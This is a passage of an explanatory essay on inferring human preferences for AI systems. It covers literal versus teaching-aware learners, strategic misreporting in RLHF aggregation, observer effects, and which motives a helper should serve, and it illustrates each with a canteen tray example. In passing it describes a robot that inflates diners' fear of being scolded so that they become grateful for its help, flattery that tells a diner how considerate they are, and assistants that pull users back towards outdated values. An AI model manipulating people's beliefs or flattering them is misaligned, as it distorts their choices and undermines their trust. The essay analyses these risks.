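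Suppose the robot starts with even odds that the grass is forbidden and sees someone keep to the pavement. If it assumes that the person isn't teaching, the probability that the grass is forbidden rises to two thirds. If it assumes that they are teaching, it becomes certain. But when the grass is allowed, a person who isn't teaching still keeps to the pavement half the time, and a robot that assumes they are teaching then becomes certain that the grass is forbidden. If the robot instead assumes that a real teacher isn't teaching, at worst it is less confident than it should be in a correct conclusion.

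Milli and Dragan prove that, in any game where the two players share a payoff, a literal robot with a person who teaches does at least as well as a robot that expects teaching with a person who isn't teaching. They assume that teaching improves on ordinary behaviour, so a literal robot does at least as well with a person who teaches as with one who doesn't. With a person who isn't teaching, the literal robot does at least as well as the robot that expects teaching, because it has the right model of the person.

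They checked this on demonstrations by 60 people, who crossed a grid of tiles in three colours. Each colour was either safe or took away 2 points. Some participants earned points only for themselves. Others knew that another person would learn from their path, and earned a bonus based on that person's score. As the theorem predicts, a robot built to expect teaching did significantly worse with the first group than a literal robot did with the second. Surprisingly, even with people who were trying to teach, the literal robot did slightly better, though not significantly.

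One reason may be that people teach unevenly. The literal model described 30% of the would-be teachers better than the teaching model did. In simulations, this lowered accuracy to 90% for the robot that expected teaching, a drop too small to explain the result. Giving the robot a model that predicted people's actions better didn't help. As Shah and colleagues found with learned planners, a model can predict behaviour well and still recover the reward poorly.

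This favours using a literal learner in the canteen when it is unclear whether diners are teaching it, as long as they want it to learn the truth.

### Acting for the observer

The mathematics of teaching works just as well for deception. *Acting as Inverse Inverse Planning* (Chandra, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes software that animates characters so that viewers draw a chosen conclusion. It models the viewer as an IRL observer and searches for the actions that make that conclusion most probable. For example, a baby that wants a cupcake may take a longer route to it if the short route would suggest that the baby wants candy. In one study, viewers were nine times as likely to recognise the relationship between two characters in these animations as in ones where the characters simply pursued their goals.

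The software can also generate deliberately misleading behaviour. In one animation, a robot pushes a piece of cheese towards a tile as if to help the cheese, then keeps pushing and traps it against a wall. A person who understands how a machine learns could likewise plan their behaviour to mislead it.

In the tray example, a diner can mislead the machine with little effort. Suppose the diner has no liking for returning trays but wants the machine to infer one. Each return multiplies the odds of a liking of 3.39 over no liking by about 6.7, so three staged returns, which take 6 units of effort, move the odds from even to about 300 to 1. If the machine took the staging into account, the same three returns would leave the odds even, because a diner with no liking would perform them too.

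In *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024) had people accept or reject offers in the ultimatum game. Across five experiments, people who knew their choices would train an AI did more to teach it to make fair offers, whether or not they could benefit from the training themselves. They were more likely to seek a fair share even when it lost them money, according to Washington University in St. Louis' article *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*. An AI trained as if these choices were typical would overestimate how much people will give up for fairness when they aren't training an AI.

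The researchers didn't ask people about their motives. Kool suggests that participants may not have been thinking about the AI's future behaviour, and that the setting may just have brought out a natural tendency to reject unfair offers. The experiments therefore show that people behave differently when they train an AI, but not whether they were trying to steer it.

An audience can also change people's behaviour in ways other than making them kinder. University of St. Gallen's *Artificial intelligence assessment changes human behaviour* describes twelve studies of job applications, with 13,342 participants, in which people tried to seem more analytical and less intuitive when they thought an AI would assess them. They did this because they believed that AI values these traits, as Rotterdam School of Management (2025) explains. These machines were judging people instead of learning what they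 wanted, but a machine that learns from people also needs to know what they think it is looking for if it is to correct for its own presence.

### Several people, one machine

Developers often train language models by asking people which of two responses is better and inferring a reward from the answers. When people disagree, each may gain by exaggerating. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that people are tempted to do this once they understand how the developer combines their answers. Standard methods resemble the Borda count, a voting rule that gives an option one point for every rival ranked below it. Under this rule, a voter can help their favourite by ranking its strongest rival last.

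A method is strategyproof if nobody can do better by misreporting, whatever the others report. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows that existing methods lack this property and can fail badly as a result. In the paper's worst case, a single dissenter ruins the result for everyone else by claiming to care strongly about a feature that nobody, including the dissenter, cares about.

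Suppose five diners want a robot to wait 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8 minutes before clearing, and the robot waits for the average of the times they ask for. If they all answer honestly, it waits 6 minutes. But the diner who wants 8 can raise the average to 8 by asking for 18. If the robot uses the median instead, it still waits 6 minutes, and no false answer from that diner can bring the wait closer to 8.

But the median doesn't reflect how strongly people feel. If music at lunch makes three diners 1 unit better off each and the other two 5 units worse off each, the median diner wants music, even though playing it makes the group 7 units worse off in total.

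Another strategyproof method is a random dictatorship, which picks one person at random and does what they want. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) analyses this method among others. Nobody gains by lying, because a person's report matters only if they are picked. Suppose that five diners each have a different favourite menu, worth 1 unit to them and nothing to the others, while a compromise menu is worth 0.9 to everybody. The random dictatorship gives each diner an average of 0.2 units, less than a quarter of what the compromise would give.

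Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with k people, no strategyproof method can guarantee more than 1/k of the best possible average welfare. The proof uses the classic theorem that a strategyproof voting rule must either let one voter decide or restrict the choice to two fixed options.

This is a worst case, and they offer a compromise that relies on extra assumptions. Their method estimates each person's weight on each feature, takes the median weight for each feature, and plans cautiously to allow for errors in the estimates. The limit on what anyone can gain by lying shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons each person makes, so 100 times as many comparisons cut it to a tenth. The method requires that the machine can adjust every feature independently, and that the comparisons cover every policy a lie might bring about. Its performance also depends on the median weight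 approaching the average as more people take part, which wouldn't happen if the canteen remained split over music.

Other recent proposals involve different trade-offs. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) gives up strict strategyproofness and limits how much groups can gain by misreporting. In the two-party model of *The Alignment Game* (2025), neither party can gain by lying, but fairness, equal influence and coverage of both parties' preferences can't all hold at once. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) considers repeated feedback, such as from users of a navigation app. Repetition gives people more opportunity to misreport because an answer today can increase their influence later.

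These guarantees cover only one motive for lying. Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that people care about what the machine does. But a diner who wants to sound considerate may say that the robot should put the cleaner first. That diner gains from the answer itself, and a strategyproof method does not remove that gain.

### A recorder in the empty room

The empty room was useful because diners had no audience there, but a visible recorder gives them one. Suppose diners respond to it half as strongly as to a roomful of people, so that it adds 1.12 units to the motive for returning a tray. Lone diners will then return 57% of their trays instead of 30%. A learner that ignores the recorder's effect will infer a private liking of 2.27 units, almost twice the true 1.15.

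The error can also go the other way. Suppose the diners think the manager will use the recordings to decide whether the night shift needs a cleaner. If a cleaner would make every later lunch 0.5 units better, the cleaner is worth 4.5 units at δ = 0.9. A diner who thinks one abandoned tray raises the chance of getting a cleaner by 10 percentage points expects to gain an extra 0.45 units by leaving it. If the recorder has no other effect, the return rate falls to 21%.

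The learner could measure its own effect. The manager might announce that the recorder will run at every meal one month and at a random half of meals the next, without saying which meals. If the effect on the log-odds scale is proportional to the chance of being recorded, the return rates will be 57% and 43%. Extending the line to a zero chance of being recorded recovers the unwatched rate of 30%. However, Treiman and colleagues found that people who had trained an AI kept up their changed behaviour even after learning that their choices would no longer be used. If diners do the same, the second month will still carry the effect of the first, and the learner will overestimate the unwatched rate.

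Hidden recording would avoid these problems, but the diners haven't agreed to it. It would be informative because people who think they are alone may do things they would not choose to reveal. A helper meant to serve the diners' wishes should count their wish not to be watched. Hidden recording may also stop working once diners discover it, because they may then suspect a recorder in every empty room and no longer act as they would if nobody were watching.

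The manager could instead ask diners to consent to being recorded at unannounced times, or count the trays on the rack at the end of each shift. A count gives the return rate without identifying anyone, unless only one person works that night. But diners who know about the count may change what they do, and those who refuse to be recorded may differ from those who agree.

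## Which inferred motives a helper should serve

Suppose the manager buys a robot to carry trays to the rack for diners. The robot needs to know why diners return their trays, because diners who behave identically may need different help. It could ignore their motives if it only had to forecast how many trays will end up at the rack, since a motive worth 3.39 units predicts an 80% return rate in the full room whether it is a taste, a fear or a rule.

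| Why the diner returns the tray | What the robot should do | What happens if it takes every tray unasked |
|---|---|---|
| They like doing it | Leave the tray to them | They lose something they enjoy |
| They overrate the risk of a scolding | Tell them how rare scoldings are, then offer to take it | They save effort but stay afraid |
| They rightly expect a reproach | Take it, if the neighbours accept that | They save effort, unless the neighbours think them lazy |
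| They follow a shared rule | Find out what the rule requires | This satisfies "trays go back" but breaks "clear up after yourself" |
| They want to be considerate | Keep the rack clear and let them carry the tray | They lose a chance to show or feel that they are considerate |
| They are committed to doing it | Offer, and accept a refusal | They lose the chance to do what they think is right |

Commitment poses a problem for a robot that maximises welfare. If Sen is right that people's choices do not always serve their own welfare, a diner may be worse off for returning the tray and still not want anyone to stop them.

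Guessing wrong can do harm. If we ignore random error, a diner with a liking of 3.39 is 1.39 units better off after carrying the tray, and loses that gain if the robot takes it. A diner who returns the tray only to avoid a reproach saves 2 units of effort if the robot takes it. If the two types are equally common, taking every tray yields an average gain of about 0.3 units. Asking first raises this to 1 unit, because the robot then takes only the trays that diners want it to take. Asking is therefore worthwhile unless the question bothers diners by more than 0.7 units, or they give the answer that makes them look good.

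### When doing the act for someone spoils it

Self-image makes even an honest answer hard to use. Suppose that in the earlier signalling model, where λ is the weight on image, caring diners get their 1.5 units only if they spare the cleaner *themselves*. At λ = 0.75, they may refuse the robot's offer and carry their own trays, although, as before, they would be better off if nobody carried a tray. The robot could achieve this by taking every tray without asking, but the diners would refuse that if asked.

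At λ = 1.5, caring diners also refuse, but they get 1 unit from carrying the tray and only 0.75 if the robot takes it. Ignoring their refusals therefore harms them, although it helps caring diners in the other canteen, where the refusals look the same. An observer could try to estimate λ by paying people to return trays, but would have to trust the signalling model to interpret the results.

Bernheim, Kim and Taubinsky (2024), in *Welfare and the Act of Choosing*, call this the Non-Comparability Problem. They illustrate it with Norma, who has to divide some money with a friend. Norma always splits it equally because she can't bear to be responsible for leaving the friend with nothing. She really wants someone else to decide and to give her everything. Offering to decide for her doesn't help, because she would feel responsible for accepting.

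The mathematics is short. Let U(X, x) be a person's utility from choosing x when the available options are X. Now add any function W(X) that depends only on the options:

U₂(X, x) = U(X, x) + W(X)

Both utilities predict the same choice from every set of options, because W is the same for everything in the set. But a helper often changes the set, and then W can determine whether the person ends up better or worse off. Bernheim and colleagues prove that watching people choose between sets of options doesn't solve the problem, since choosing a set can also produce guilt or pride.

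They tested this online with 2,365 people, who chose how to divide money with a partner. In one choice, the participant could split the money at $2 each or keep $4 and leave the partner nothing. In other rounds, a computer picked the division. Participants rated their guilt, pride, financial satisfaction and four other reactions. The researchers used the choices to estimate how much each reaction mattered, then compared the same division when the participant chose it and when the computer did.

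People felt more guilt about an unequal division, and more pride in a fair one, when they had chosen it themselves. Overall, they were better off with any given division if the computer had picked it without revealing the alternative, and the difference was larger for unequal divisions. Their choices therefore overstated how much they wanted someone to give them the fair division.

This doesn't justify letting robots take over. In a separate survey about measures such as regular reminders to deal with important decisions, people expected to benefit more if taking part was voluntary. The method also assumes that people ultimately want certain mental states, and a committed diner would deny this.

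### Serving every motive as it stands

One response is to serve whatever motives people have. Anyone who wants to discount some of them needs a standard, and behaviour can't supply one, since the planner–reward theorem shows that any reward can fit the same behaviour when paired with some planner. A designer who treats odd motives as errors may discount customs they don't understand, such as the Awá's warm arrows. Wanting to avoid a frosty lunch isn't foolish either, since the diner would have to sit through it.

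A helper can change the motives it serves. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that a standard based only on satisfying expressed preferences can't distinguish a system that respects people's agency from one that shapes what they want. For example, a robot could tell diners that their neighbours are watching and raise their estimate of the risk of being scolded from 2% to 34%. It could then collect their trays, and they would be grateful.

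A helper may also hold people back without trying to influence them. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model a population in which everyone has an AI assistant. People's values move towards those of their neighbours and towards whatever works in current conditions. The assistant pulls them back towards its record of what they used to value. Leaving out neighbours and random changes, and supposing that conditions change at a steady speed v, their equations imply that a person's values trail behind by

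lag = (v / w) × (1 + a / m)

where w is how fast the person learns from experience, a is the strength of the assistant's pull and m is how fast it updates its record. With v = 0.01 and w = 0.1, a person without an assistant trails by 0.1. An assistant with a = 0.2 and m = 0.05 increases the lag to 0.5, but one that updates ten times as fast increases it only to 0.14.

In the model, people use an assistant more when it matches their values, whether or not those values still suit the world. They can therefore keep trusting an assistant that has become outdated along with them, which Tomašev and colleagues call a trust trap. However, the researchers assume the assistant's pull toward past values rather than deriving it, and they define useful values as those that fit current conditions. By that definition, someone who resists a bad norm would score poorly, although Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge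 that such resistance can be morally necessary.

### Discounting error and fear

A second response is to discount motives that depend on mistakes or fear. The case for this is strongest when almost nobody wants the norm. In pluralistic ignorance, people misjudge what others in their group do or approve of, and conform to a standard that few of them hold. Ross and Wang (2025), in *Modelling conditionally respected social norms*, give the example of American college students who overestimate how much their peers binge drink. Drinking gradually declined as those estimates came down.

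Suppose each diner in the full room thinks that 30 of the 40 others silently disapprove of abandoned trays, and that each disapproving neighbour takes away 0.113 units. The total expected loss is 3.39 units, which is enough for an 80% return rate. An anonymous poll then shows that only four people mind. If fear of disapproval was the diners' only motive, the expected loss drops to 0.45 units and the return rate to 18%.

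A robot that acts on these diners' fear by returning their trays will save them some effort but help sustain the norm. Even if the diners wish the norm would go away, a newcomer who sees the robot return tray after tray will infer that there is one, provided the newcomer thinks the diners asked for this because they approve of returning trays.

Ross and Wang distinguish this from preference falsification, Timur Kuran's term for hiding one's real opinion to avoid sanctions. In Kuran's account, people weigh others' approval against the benefit of speaking sincerely. Here the fear of sanctions may be accurate, since neighbours who secretly agree with a diner might still scold them to protect their own reputations. Correcting one person's beliefs won't make it safe to leave a tray. But once enough people speak up, support for the norm can collapse quickly, as support for communist governments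 did in Eastern Europe.

But removing a fear can hurt other people. Ross and Wang cite survey experiments supporting the idea that people with nativist opinions learned from Donald Trump's first election victory that their opinions were more common than they had thought, and so could be voiced openly. Fear of disapproval had kept them from voicing those opinions, and the people this fear protected might not want a helper to discount it. Kuran also observed that people sometimes come to hold the opinions they once faked, so a helper that exposes the origin of such a preference isn't uncovering a truer one.

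Shame and pride raise a different problem, because they matter to people even if a helper disapproves of them. *Measuring the Welfare Effects of Shame and Pride* (Butera, Metcalfe and colleagues, 2022) puts a monetary value on public recognition in experiments on exercise and charitable behaviour. Recognition encouraged good behaviour in every experiment, but high performers gained a lot from it and low performers lost a lot. *Replication Report* (Fries, 2023) reproduces the results of one of these experiments, on effort, and finds them robust.

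Suppose the manager puts up a screen showing who returned their trays. At λ = 1.5, caring diners gain 0.75 units of image and indifferent ones lose 0.75, compared with a canteen where nobody's behaviour reveals anything. If shame hurts twice as much as pride pleases, the average diner loses 0.375 units, before counting effort or the benefit to the cleaner. A manager who counts trays will consider the screen a success, and one who ignores shame as an unworthy motive will miss the harm.

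The measured values may be inaccurate, however. Bernheim and colleagues list the study by Butera and colleagues among those that infer the value of a situation from what people would give up to enter or avoid it. This method works only if choosing to enter or avoid the situation doesn't itself cause pride or shame.

*Position* (2026), an essay on whose values AI should follow, argues for going further than correcting false beliefs. It claims that even coherent preferences often lead societies into dysfunction, and that AI should instead meet standards people aspire to on reflection, such as being accurate rather than flattering. This would rule out the easiest way to serve a diner's self-image, which is to tell them how considerate they are and leave the tray where it is. But somebody has to decide which aspirations count, and people may disagree about aspirations as much as they do about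 preferences.

### Asking what a want is for

A helper could discount errors more precisely if it knew why someone wants something. Ordinary IRL doesn't record this, as de Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, points out. If Miriam gets a flu vaccine, an IRL system may conclude that she finds being vaccinated rewarding, when she only wants to avoid flu. He proposes inferring values from other values as well as from acts. The value of an outcome o is its intrinsic value r(o) plus the difference it makes to other outcomes x that the person cares about:

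V(o) = r(o) + Σ [V(x) − V(not x)] × [P(x | o) − P(x | not o)]

The probabilities are the person's own beliefs. Suppose a diner believes that returning the tray lowers the chance of a scolding from 34% to zero, and a scolding takes away 10 units. Returning the tray is then worth 3.4 units to them, even if r(o) is zero. If the real chance is 2%, the helper can tell them so, which lowers the value of returning the tray to 0.2 units without changing how much they dislike scoldings. The helper can also predict that this diner will be happy for the robot to take the tray, as long as that prevents the scolding equally well.

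The same reasoning applies to situations that have never come up. De Font-Reaulx is confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin doesn't want a scorpion in the bedroom, although he has never seen how the cousin behaves around scorpions. He infers this from the value people place on their health.

The paper proposes this but doesn't test it on people. The proposal also needs evidence about beliefs, because a diner who returns trays to avoid scoldings may act identically to one who does it to feel considerate. De Font-Reaulx leaves open what to do about mistakes, such as whether an AI should help someone get cigarettes if they smoke only because they wrongly think it is harmless.

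### Rules that people could agree on

A third response is to stop treating preferences as the target. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that an AI system should follow standards suited to its social role, and that the people it affects should negotiate and agree on those standards. Their main reason is that preferences change over time and depend on other people. Some come from oppressive or addictive surroundings. A helper can't determine from preferences alone which ones to serve, so it needs another standard.

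They suggest that an AI assistant should follow the ideal of a good human assistant, who admits uncertainty about what a person wants, leaves hard choices to that person, lets their values develop and refuses to harm others. They think developers already do something like this, since people who rate a language model's answers usually judge whether the answers are helpful, harmless or truthful, not whether they personally enjoy them.

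In the canteen, the diners, the cleaner and the manager might agree that the robot will take a tray on request, never report who left one and never push in at the rack. They would not first have to work out how much of the 3.39 units comes from fear and how much from self-image. Agreeing on three rules is also easier than agreeing on how to weigh everyone's preferences.

*Social Contract AI* (Fränken, Kwok and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to have a machine learn such rules. Simulated players, run by GPT-4, played the ultimatum game while following a shared policy such as "be selfish when making offers". An assistant, also run by GPT-4, started with a random written policy and rewrote it after each of five training rounds to match the group. In groups with a single policy, its offers were close to the players' after one revision.

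When 80% of the players were selfish and 20% altruistic, the assistant became selfish in about 80% of runs and altruistic in about 20%. This is closer to the random dictatorship described earlier than to a compromise. A selfish policy learned with dollars did not carry over to dividing grams of medicine, where the assistant's offers mostly followed the altruistic leaning the researchers had given it.

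The larger problem is that the assistant copied what the group did. A group can behave selfishly without agreeing that selfishness is right, and a norm that survives through pluralistic ignorance would easily pass this test. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) instead proposes that AI systems follow what people would accept after fair deliberation, using quicker approximations when they lack the time or computing power to work that out. *Positive Alignment* (2026) says that the standards of a role may sometimes override preferences. Even learning an existing norm remains hard, as the NormGym results showed.

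People may also fail to agree. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that this often matters little, because people who don't affect each other can use separate assistants. In other cases, an AI system could follow the rules that people *would* agree to. But to predict those rules, it would need to know what people want and why, which the rules were supposed to make unnecessary. For example, diners who fear reproaches would welcome a robot that takes every tray, and the cleaner might too, unless the robot threatened their job. Diners who like carrying trays would object.

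Once the group has settled on a rule, the robot can often help without knowing each person's motive. "Ask before taking a tray" works for diners who enjoy the walk, fear reproach or feel committed, as long as they answer honestly. It doesn't work for someone like Norma, who will refuse the offer and wish the robot had never asked.
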